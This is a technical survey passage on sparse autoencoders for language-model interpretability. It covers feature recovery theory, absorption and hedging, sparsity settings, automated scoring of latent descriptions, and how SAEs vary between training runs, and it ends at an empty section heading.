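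It's unclear how much the newer designs have solved. In feature splitting, one general latent in a small dictionary breaks up into several narrower ones in a large dictionary. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem whether Matryoshka training resolves this, though Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page presents the method as a way to find more useful concepts and resolve flaws in SAEs.

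## Theory and synthetic data: when the true features can be recovered

All current SAE designs reward a small reconstruction error and few active latents. An SAE that did perfectly on both would have found the true features only if no other dictionary could do equally well. A dictionary is identifiable if the activations determine it up to the order and scale of its directions. Order and scale always remain undetermined, because reordering the latents changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents, and the same is true of doubling a direction's length while halving its coefficients.

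### When a dictionary is unique

A simpler problem is to find the coefficients when the directions are already known. If two different codes, each with at most $K$ active features, produced the same activation, their difference would be a combination of at most $2K$ directions, with nonzero coefficients, that sums to zero. This is impossible if every set of $2K$ directions is linearly independent, so in that case each activation has only one such code.

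The red, green and blue directions from the earlier example, 120 degrees apart in a plane, pass this test when only one colour is present at a time but fail it when two can be present, because red equals minus green minus blue. Forbidding negative coefficients, as most SAEs do, removes this ambiguity.

Nobody can check every set of directions in a large space, but compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, provides a general condition. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, use it for $N$ features in $M$ dimensions. Up to a constant factor, it requires

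$$M > K\log\frac{N}{K} .$$

The directions must also have the restricted isometry property, which means that turning a sparse code into an activation roughly preserves the code's length. Random directions usually have this property. With 16,000 features and 50 active at once, the right-hand side is about 290, so GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions might be enough.

Finding the directions as well is harder and depends on which features occur together. Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B has (0, 1). If they always occur together at equal strength, every activation lies on the line through (1, 1). One latent can describe all of them, and the data look the same as if there were only one feature. If each feature sometimes occurs alone, activations also fall along both axes, and an SAE that learns both directions can represent each of those activations with one latent.

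*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui et al., 2026) proves that the true features can be recovered when they are extremely sparse and their directions are all at least 90 degrees apart. The angle condition is strict because an $n$-dimensional space has room for at most $2n$ such directions, far fewer than superposition is supposed to allow.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, makes no assumptions about how the data arose and derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet. The analysis covers SAEs with an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder. For two latents $a$ and $b$, each silent on some inputs, with an angle $\theta$ between their directions, one condition reduces to

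$$\min_{z_a=0}\frac{z_b}{m_b}\;\le\;1-\cos\theta\;\le\;\max_{z_a=0}\frac{z_b}{m_b} .$$

Here $m_b$ is the average strength of $b$ over all inputs, while the minimum and maximum cover only inputs on which $a$ is inactive. Suppose $a$ is "dog" and $b$ is "labrador". Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is too, so both ends of the range are zero and $\theta$ must be zero. The two latents would then have the same direction, making them duplicates. An optimal dictionary of this kind therefore can't contain both a general feature and a special case of it, even if the network represents both. Categories that never occur together, such as "mammal" and "fish", meet the condition at any angle if each is absent at least half the time.

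Hierarchy is probably the most serious way real activations break the assumptions behind recovery, because language is full of concepts that are special cases of others, such as labrador and dog. Some features may also be active too often to count as sparse. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary splits a one-dimensional variable that is active more than half the time into two latents with opposite directions. Other researchers had already found such pairs in Google's Gemma 2. Researchers also can't check whether the true feature directions satisfy the restricted isometry property, because they don't know those directions.

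Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 3,700 sufficiently active latents, which form about 14 million pairs. No pair violated it on web text like the training data, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one latent fired rarely on English text, where it responded to French loan words, but widely on French text. So the dictionary was fitted to a particular mix of text as well as to the network.

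### The amortisation gap

An SAE can learn the right dictionary directions and still compute the wrong codes. Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every input, whereas an SAE applies the same learned function to every input, a matrix multiplication followed by a simple non-linearity. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) therefore describes an SAE as an amortised approximation to sparse coding. The amortisation gap is the resulting loss of accuracy compared with the best sparse codes for the same inputs.

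O'Neill and colleagues prove that this gap can't be zero when there are more features than dimensions and any two or more of them can occur together. This holds even if a slower method could recover every code exactly.

In the three-colour example, a latent for red gives the wrong amount of red for some mixtures, such as full red with full green, because it has only one encoder direction and no direction in the plane is at right angles to both green and blue. A slower method can first find that this mixture's activation lies between red and green, then solve two equations for two unknowns to get the correct amounts, 1 and 1.

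In experiments with 16 features in eight dimensions and three features active at a time, sparse coding's codes matched the true ones over 10% better than an SAE's, as measured by correlation. Its directions were also about 10% better. The gap was wider with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features.

On GPT-2 Small, O'Neill and colleagues gave the encoder an extra hidden layer and kept the ordinary linear decoder. The normalised error fell from 0.061 to 0.055 and the average L0 from 35.7 to 31.1, but the share of dead latents doubled to 22%. Sparse coding had a higher error, 0.070, though it used fewer latents and they hadn't optimised it for that scale. The only SAEs they tested were ReLU SAEs, but the argument with the colours also applies to TopK and JumpReLU, since both read each strength along a single direction.

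A better encoder doesn't solve the problem with dogs and labradors. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out more generally that getting closer to the best sparse code doesn't show that this code uses the intended features.

### The geometry each design assumes

The sparsity rule also restricts which concepts a latent can pick out. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out where in activation space each design's latents can be active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. If three clusters of activations lie on a line, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the origin, no flat boundary isolates the middle one.

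TopK latents compete with one another, and each is active in wedge-shaped regions that extend outwards from the origin. TopK can therefore separate concepts that lie in different directions, but it separates concepts poorly when they differ only in distance from the origin. Using a fixed $k$ also amounts to assuming that every concept needs the same number of latents.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters, each standing for a concept. They scored latents with F1, which is 1 when a latent fires on every example of a concept and on nothing else. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. A second test used five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded that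 cluster's number of dimensions, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

They also built a new design, SpaDE, whose latents respond to how close an activation is to learned points. It scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. But they designed SpaDE and the tests around the same two properties, and they don't claim it is the best design in general. SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts and can learn latents that are too specialised.

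These clusters also differ from superposition because only one concept is present at a time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that treat concepts as directions from those that treat them as points. This distinction also matters for curved structures.

### Absorption: "starts with S" and "short"

Hierarchy among features can prevent their recovery, even when the features are sparse, orthogonal directions. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a spelling example.

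Suppose a network represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1). The activation for "sand" is then (1, 0). The activation for "short" is (1, 1), since "short" also starts with S. Out of every 100 tokens, 20 are other words that start with S, five are "short", and 75 have neither feature. Two dictionaries reconstruct all of these activations perfectly:

| | Separate latents | After absorption |
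|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of latent 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Code for "sand" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for "short" | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents per 100 tokens | 20 + 2 × 5 = 30 | 20 + 5 = 25 |
| L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

In the second dictionary, the latent for "short" also supplies the "starts with S" direction, so latent 1, the general latent, doesn't need to fire on "short". If the encoder uses (1, −1) for latent 1, the dot product is 1 with "sand" and 0 with "short". Latent 1 still looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it misses "short".

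Absorption also lowers the L1 penalty. If every direction has length one, latent 2 needs a coefficient of $\sqrt2$ on "short". The coefficients then sum to an average of $0.20 + 0.05 \times 1.41$, or about 0.27 per token. This is still below the 0.30 for separate latents, so the training objective does not favor them.

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on four artificial features, including a general one active 25% of the time and a specific one active 5% of the time. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When the specific feature occurred only alongside the general one, the SAE learned the second dictionary in the table. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the effect was weaker, with the general latent firing at reduced strength instead of not firing at all.

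The same thing happened in a real language model. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 detected tokens starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction aligned with a "starts with S" probe only about a fifth as well as latent 6510's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

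To test whether this contribution mattered, Chanin and colleagues prompted the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off latents one at a time. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching the latent off had no significant effect. The model was therefore using spelling information that the SAE had moved into a latent for one word.

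They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it requires the general latent not to activate at all and one other latent to have a much larger effect than the rest. The measure also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

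### Splitting and hedging

Feature splitting in wider dictionaries has a similar cause. A text about algebra might activate both a "maths" latent and an "algebra" latent. A dictionary with a separate latent for each branch of maths, but none for maths in general, needs only one active latent for the same text. Dorrell treats absorption as a version of splitting in which the general latent remains but activates only for cases the specific latents don't cover.

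With an L1 penalty and unlimited latents, the best dictionary can give every direction in which an activation lies its own latent, so splitting doesn't stop at a natural list of features. For example, two latents along the axes need coefficients that add up to 7 to represent the activation (3, 4), but one latent pointing at (3, 4) needs a coefficient of only 5, which gives a smaller penalty. In Dorrell's calculation, activations close to the SAE's offset can be exceptions and may need no latent.

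Splitting can be fairly harmless. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens starting with capital L and lowercase l. Both were easy to find, and a classifier using both detected the letter much better than one using either alone. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent seems to work until someone tests it on an exception.

Dictionaries that are too narrow have a different problem, called feature hedging, in which a latent mixes in part of a related feature that has no latent of its own. Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0), feature B has (0, 1), and B accompanies A 40% of the time but never occurs alone. The SAE has one latent for both features and zero offset. If the latent points along A, it reconstructs A perfectly but misses B, for an average squared error of 0.4 per occurrence of A. If it points along (1, 0.5), the error is 0.2 whether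 or not B is present. Training on reconstruction error therefore favours the mixed direction, which matches neither feature.

Absorption comes from pressure to activate fewer latents, so it can occur without any reconstruction error. Hedging reduces reconstruction error that the SAE can't otherwise avoid. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but allows more splitting and absorption.

### The wrong number of active latents

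The same mixing can happen in a wide dictionary if L0 is too low. When an activation contains two features but the SAE can use only one latent, a mixture of their directions gives a smaller error than either direction alone. If L0 is too high, the SAE can also learn impure directions, because it can combine several of them to reconstruct an activation accurately. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) claims that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features.

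*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) contains a clear example. It trained TopK SAEs on artificial activations that represented 22 known features well, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions are identical. The averages over three training runs were:

| Latents allowed ($k$) | Reconstruction loss | Features recovered |
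|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01064 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.00031 | 11% |

Choosing among these SAEs by reconstruction loss would select the one that recovered the fewest features. An L1 SAE with about four active latents recovered 77% of the features, and L1 SAEs also recovered fewer features as more latents became active.

The pattern is less clear in real language models. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents in SAEs with a low L0 rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many correct tokens. With a high L0, they missed fewer correct tokens but fired on the wrong letter more often. The best results came with 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as optimal, because the results also varied by letter.

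Training an SAE with the correct L0 doesn't guarantee that it recovers the true features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated activations with an average of 20 active features and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data.

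The dictionary in this test had 32 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, which implies 100 dimensions. If the data had as many features as the SAE had latents, the compressed-sensing formula gives $20 \ln 160$, or about 101. The test was therefore close to the theoretical limit, but the formula has an unknown constant, so it is hard to say which side of the limit the test was on. TopK's success shows that recovery was possible in at least one version.

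### Group Bias Adaptation

The right number of active latents may vary between inputs, so one option is to control how often each latent fires instead of how many fire at once. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data and found that a latent reliably learned a feature when it fired about as often as the feature occurred. A range of firing frequencies worked, but this range narrowed as superposition increased.

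Their method, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), uses this finding as follows:

1. Divide the latents into groups, usually ten, with target frequencies that fall by a constant factor from one group to the next. A typical range is from 50% of inputs down to 0.1% or less.
2. Train the directions on reconstruction error alone, keeping the biases fixed.
3. Every 50 updates or so, measure how often each latent fires. Lower its bias if it fires more often than its target, and raise its bias if it almost never fires.

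Chen and colleagues compared GBA with TopK on 128 artificial features in 42 dimensions. Half of the inputs contained three active features and the other half contained 20, so no single $k$ suited both. They measured recovery at two thresholds of cosine similarity, 0.8 and 0.9, which correspond to angles of about 37 and 26 degrees:

| Method | Recovered at 0.9 | Recovered at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 20$ | 98.4% | 100% |
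| TopK, $k = 30$ | 24.2% | 98.4% |
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 23.4% | 94.5% |
| GBA, wide range of frequencies | 100% | 100% |
| GBA, unsuitable frequencies | 3.9% | 38.3% |

At the stricter threshold, raising $k$ from 20 to 50 reduced TopK's recovery from 126 of the 128 features to 30. At the looser threshold, TopK still found 121 with $k = 50$. The larger $k$ mainly made the directions less accurate, and few features disappeared from the dictionary. The experiment covered only values of $k$ well above the average number of active features, which was 11.5.

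In the last row, where the target frequencies were unsuitable, GBA recovered only five features at the stricter threshold, far fewer than TopK with any of the tested values of $k$. GBA requires researchers to choose a frequency range instead of $k$, which is easier because they can make the range wide.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a version of GBA with one group recovers every feature. The proof assumes that the feature directions are random and that each input contains exactly $s$ features, chosen at random and equal in strength. Choosing features at random rules out the hierarchies that cause absorption. The proof also requires roughly $n/p^s$ latents, for $n$ features and a target frequency $p$. With $p = 0.1$, that is 1,000 latents per feature when $s = 3$, and a million when $s = 6$. GBA worked with 64 latents per feature in the experiment above, even though half of the inputs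 had 20 active features, so the proof doesn't explain that result.

On Gemma 2 2B, GBA had an absorption score of 0.004, compared with 0.016 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.027 for TopK. These SAEs had more than 300 active latents, several times the 30 to 60 that Google DeepMind recommends for its newer Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. Absorption tends to be rarer when more latents are active, so the comparison doesn't show how GBA would perform in the usual range.

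### Board games and formal languages

Board games and artificial grammars fall between invented activations and real language. Researchers train a transformer on game transcripts or on sentences from a grammar they wrote. The researchers know the position on the board or the part of speech of every word, but the activations come from a trained network.

Chanin and colleagues recount that one group used non-linear probes to recover Othello board positions from a transformer trained on move sequences, and that later work used linear directions to both read and change the model's representation of the board. Karvonen and colleagues then built measures of SAE quality from chess and Othello positions. These measures need no human judgement about what a latent means, because the rules of the game determine what is on each square.

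Hindupur and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 128-token strings from a small grammar with English word order. They then fitted SAEs to the activations in the middle and looked for latents that matched parts of speech. The results resembled those with artificial clusters. TopK needed different values of $k$ to reconstruct different parts of speech well, and the F1 scores of ReLU and JumpReLU latents peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech. SpaDE's best latents had F1 scores of 1.

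In these tests, researchers know the facts about the input but not the features that the network uses. An Othello network might represent whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black. An SAE that recovered this feature perfectly would score badly on a test for black discs. A low score could therefore mean that the SAE is poor or that the researchers guessed wrong about which features the network uses.

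### From synthetic data to a real model

Failures on synthetic data are usually more informative than successes. If a method misses features in data that fit the linear representation hypothesis exactly, there's little reason to trust it on activations that may not. Synthetic data also let researchers change one thing at a time. Chanin and colleagues could attribute absorption to hierarchy because the same SAE recovered the same four features when they occurred independently.

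Success on synthetic data shows that a method works on similar data, and small changes to the data can reverse the result. Xiao and Wilson trained SAEs on two versions of the same activations. One kept the unequal stretching that a network's output layer applies to different directions, and the other removed it. Removing the stretching raised the recovery score from 0.50 to 0.84 when they generated the features before the stretching, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they generated the features afterward. With a real network, nobody knows in advance which case applies.

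Researchers therefore can't use synthetic tests to determine which SAE has recovered a real model's features, or which $k$ to use. Lamsiyah and colleagues read the results for TopK and GBA as evidence that recovery is sensitive to the settings, not as a ranking of methods for language models. But theory and toy data do lead to specific predictions about real SAEs, such as which latents will fail to activate on which words. Researchers can test these predictions without knowing the true features, as Chanin and colleagues did when they switched off the latent for "short".

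## Language models: describing features and scoring the descriptions

To interpret a latent in a language model, researchers usually describe in a few words what the texts that activate it have in common, then test whether the description predicts where else the latent will be active. Because a dictionary can have millions of latents, other language models now write and test most of the descriptions.

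### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

In 2023, two groups found many latents with recognisable meanings in small language models. Cunningham and colleagues worked mostly on the residual streams of two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. One latent responded mainly to apostrophes, and two others responded to apostrophes in narrower contexts, such as "I'll" and "don't".

Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for their one-layer model. It included latents for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. They had picked these examples because they were easy to check, so one team member also rated a wider sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The rater scored 412 sets of examples from 162 latents and neurons, and considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median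 was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, so the rater couldn't guess what a typical neuron represented. The ratings came from only one person, who belonged to the team that built the SAE, but the blinding makes such a large gap hard to dismiss.

It was still unclear whether the method would work on a large model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model, training dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The share of dead latents rose from 2% in the smallest dictionary to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

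Some of these latents were much more abstract than the ones for apostrophes. One responded to the names of functions that perform addition in computer code. It also responded to a function that called another function to do the adding, but not when the second function multiplied instead. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge later became famous because increasing its activity made the model write that it was the bridge. The latent also responded to descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

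Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the SAE had merely found neurons from earlier layers. Of the latents they sampled from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any earlier neuron.

Two weeks later, OpenAI published the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, describing its contents as "oft-interpretable patterns" (*Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*, 2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 thinks in human-understandable concepts* lists human flaws, price increases and algebraic rings among the examples. But Gao and colleagues acknowledged that when they looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones, a large fraction didn't yet fit a single concept well.

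### Open dictionaries

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4, because the companies never released the models' weights. Most independent work therefore relies on open models and published SAEs. The largest recent collection is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2025. McDougall and colleagues trained it on all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters:

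| Type | Models | Layers | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | All five | Every layer | 16,000 or 256,000 |
| SAEs with more settings | All five | Four layers each | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Transcoders | All five | Every layer | 16,000 or 256,000 |
| Crosscoders | All five | Four layers jointly | 64,000 to 1 million |
| Cross-layer transcoders | 270M and 1B | All layers jointly | 256,000 or 512,000 |

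The SAEs cover each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. Only the residual stream has dictionaries of 1 million latents. The four selected layers are about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. In the 27B model, they are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53.

Each SAE also has a version for the chat-trained model. McDougall and colleagues made these versions by training the original SAEs further on real user prompts and Gemma's responses. Researchers can therefore use closely related dictionaries to compare a model before and after chat training.

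Other releases are smaller or cover fewer designs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) published SAEs of several designs for three language models and tested public SAEs for Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

### How automated description works

Most automated descriptions follow a procedure that OpenAI researchers published in 2023 for neurons:

1. Run a large amount of text through the model and the SAE, and record how active the latent is on each token.
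2. Choose passages on which it is active, mark the active tokens, and ask a language model what they have in common. Its answer, usually a phrase or sentence, is the description.
3. Give a language model the description and some new passages, without their real activations, and ask it to predict where the latent will be active.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

Cunningham and colleagues scored descriptions by the correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that the description doesn't help. These are the results for the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, whose order is arbitrary:

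| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The highest-scoring description lists unrelated things. A score measures how well a description predicts a latent's activity, so a latent that responds to several things can score well if its description lists them all. A good score also doesn't mean that the network learned the concept during training, since SAEs trained on randomly initialised networks can sometimes score about as well.

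On average, the latents scored far higher than neurons, random directions and the directions found by two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. But this advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

Later studies scored descriptions differently. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues mixed passages that activate a latent with passages that don't, and asked a model to tell them apart using the latent's description. Latents that were active less often scored slightly better, while the dictionary's width and L0 made little difference. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a description fitted about 1,000 activations of each latent they examined, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clear match.

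Cost limits how thorough these tests can be. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that predicting the activity of 100,000 latents on one text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000. Gao and colleagues therefore tried cheaper descriptions made of short token patterns with wildcards. For each latent, they took up to 16 activating passages, found the shortest ending of each that still activated the latent at half strength or more, and tested which tokens they could blank out. They could then check many more predictions, but such patterns can't express a concept like sarcasm.

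They also replaced each latent's real activity with the activity its patterns predicted, then ran GPT-2 on the resulting reconstruction. This tests the descriptions and the dictionary together, because a clear description of an unimportant latent does little to improve GPT-2's predictions. Larger and sparser dictionaries did better on this test.

### Weak activations and near misses

The passages chosen in step 2 can make a latent look simpler than it is. Many early studies used only the strongest activations, which often resemble one another. Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens that strongly activated Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent, but only 25% of those that barely activated it. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would conclude that the latent responds to nothing but Arabic script.

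Bricken and colleagues sampled examples from the whole range of activation strengths, for both the human rater and the automated tests, because a feature could respond weakly to a second concept. Weak activations may still matter less than strong ones, which usually have more effect on the model's output. Weak activations may also come from interference between overlapping features.

The passages that *don't* activate the latent matter just as much. Templeton and colleagues investigated a latent that was active when a Python program used the misspelled variable name "rihgt". At least four descriptions fit this example. To choose between them, the researchers tried other examples, most of which were near misses for at least one description:

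| Passage | Latent active? | "Misspelling" | "Misspelling in Python" | "Misspelling in code" | "Error in code" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rihgt" in a Python program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "rihgt" in a C or Scheme program | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "rihgt" in English walking directions | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Division by zero in Python | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Only "error in code" is correct for every row. All four descriptions would have scored perfectly on a test that used misspelled Python programs and random, correctly spelled news articles. The walking directions are a hard negative, a passage that resembles the activating ones but doesn't activate the latent. Even "error in code" may be too broad, since Templeton and colleagues suspected that other latents represent other kinds of error. A harder test would use a program that misspells the variable as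 "rihgt" everywhere it appears, because that program would still run correctly.

Descriptions that are too broad can score well. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the description "stop" received a high score. Suppose a test contains ten passages with those phrases and ten random passages without the word "stop". The description gets all 20 right. If the ten random passages instead contain phrases such as "bus stop", it gets only ten right. It still predicts every real activation, so its recall is 100%, but half of the activations it predicts don't occur, so its precision is 50%. This problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose latents tend to be more specific.

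Random passages can also fail to test a description. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but is active on only one token in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 random tokens has about a 90% chance of containing no activation. In that case, the description "Socrates" would look perfectly accurate, and so would any other description that predicts no activity in the sample.

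The opposite error, where a latent is inactive on passages that fit its description, is harder to measure because it requires a representative sample of everything the description covers. Such a sample is difficult to collect for an abstract concept, but Bricken and colleagues could identify Arabic script from its characters. Their Arabic latent was inactive on the prefix "al-" ("the"), but another latent was active in exactly those places.

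### Triggers and effects

Descriptions such as "Arabic script" and "error in code" identify what activates a latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish these input descriptions from output descriptions, which predict how a latent changes the text that the model generates. For the apostrophe latent, the input description is "apostrophes" and the output description is "makes the next token more likely to be *s*", as in "let's". Cunningham and colleagues confirmed this effect by removing the latent's contribution and measuring how the model's predictions changed.

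In a one-layer model, researchers can estimate a latent's effect on the output directly from the weights, because little computation remains after the MLP. Bricken and colleagues used these estimates to test whether their descriptions of a latent's inputs also predicted its effects. They gave Claude each latent's description and a token, and asked whether the latent should make that token more likely to come next. Half of the tokens were strongly promoted by the latent, and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

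This is stronger evidence than another test on activations would be. The SAE was trained only on activations, so it couldn't have produced this agreement by fitting to their effects on later layers. But the result comes from a small model in which a latent affects the output almost directly, and the effect is likely to be less direct in early layers of a deep model.

Output descriptions may be especially important near the end of a model, where latents often help determine the next token more than they record the current one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this as one reason their latents scored poorly in the last layer. For example, a latent there might be active on many unrelated words inside brackets, each at a point where a closing bracket could come next. A describer given only the activating text may miss this pattern.

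### The atomic interpretable unit study

Averages over a dictionary usually count every latent equally, although some latents are active far more often and strongly than others. In October 2026, Zhang and Wang tested whether this equal weighting hides a problem. They argue that explaining a model's behaviour requires "atomic interpretable units", meaning latents that each represent one concept and don't duplicate one another. A dictionary should also cover all the relevant concepts, have no dead latents and use only a few latents per input.

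They measured each latent's dominance, its share of the total activity on an input $x$:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|z_i(x)|}{\sum_j |z_j(x)|} .$$

If three latents are active on an input, with coefficients of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60%, 30% and 10%. Averaging over inputs gives each latent's overall dominance. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, accounted for 7.8% of the activity on an input. In some SAEs, they accounted for more than 30%.

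Zhang and Wang ranked the latents by dominance, divided them into quarters and sampled from each. To score a description, they showed a language model three passages on which the latent had low, medium and high activity, and asked it to put them in order. Every question therefore includes a real activation and tests differences in strength. The score is the share of questions with all three passages in the correct order, so random guessing would get one in six, or about 17%.

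They evaluated more than 600 SAEs from seven collections, sampling over 28,000 latents. The most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average and the rest scored 64.1%. The difference is small, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance, and 65% of the SAEs showed it. It varied a lot between designs:

| Design | Most dominant quarter | Least dominant quarter | Most dominant quarter minus the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
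| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 69.9% | −5.9 points |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.6% | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 66.5% | −4.0 |
| ReLU | 60.5% | 62.1% | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 58.0% | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8% | 60.6% | +1.7 |

The differences for JumpReLU and Gated SAEs weren't statistically significant. The less dominant latents in these two designs score lower than those in BatchTopK, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, but their dominant latents aren't unusually clear. Zhang and Wang think the lower scores may be due to the high L0 of their JumpReLU and Gated SAEs.

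The overall gap remained when they asked for longer descriptions, used different language models to write and judge them, or compared latents that were active equally often. They also trained 210 SAEs on synthetic data with known concepts, so they didn't need a language model as judge. In these SAEs too, dominant latents were less likely to respond to only one concept.

Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as those that contribute most to the model's computation. The measure doesn't establish this, because a latent can have a large coefficient without much effect on the output. But dominant latents make up much of what someone sees when inspecting an activation, so even a small drop in their quality affects many explanations.

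Zhang and Wang also measured duplication, calling two latents redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of latents had 1.64 times as many redundant connections per latent as the average for all active latents.

Some duplicate latents have such different input descriptions that, from those descriptions alone, they seem to represent separate concepts. In an SAE for a small Pythia model, one latent was active on "the", and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Zhang and Wang added each latent's direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither latent was naturally active. Both directions usually made the same target word, "aim", more likely, and their effects on the model's predictions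 were very similar overall.

Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding and distinguish it from absorption. Among pairs of latents with similar decoder directions in trained dictionaries, 21.5% were active in largely separate places, as in sharding. In another 15.3%, one latent was active almost only where the other was.

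## Repeat training runs, random baselines and the reliability of benchmarks

A latent with an accurate description could still be an accident of one training run, so researchers train SAEs again under slightly different conditions. The latent could also reflect a pattern in the text that an SAE would find even in a network that had learned nothing. Researchers test for this by making parts of the network or the SAE random.

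### Same data, different seeds

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If SAEs recovered a fixed list of features, changing the seed should change only the order of the latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in the language model Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models and several SAE designs. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at the same sparsity, so better reconstruction didn't bring better agreement. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

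Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of different sizes. A canonical set of units would be a unique and complete list of features that don't break down any further. By moving latents between SAEs ("stitching"), they found that the dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained "meta-SAEs" on the decoder directions of other SAEs. Latents from large SAEs were often combinations of latents from a smaller one, as if "Golden Gate Bridge" were the sum of "San Francisco" and "bridge". Leask and colleagues suggest choosing an SAE's size to suit the task, or looking for canonical units by some other method.

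### The atomic-features theory

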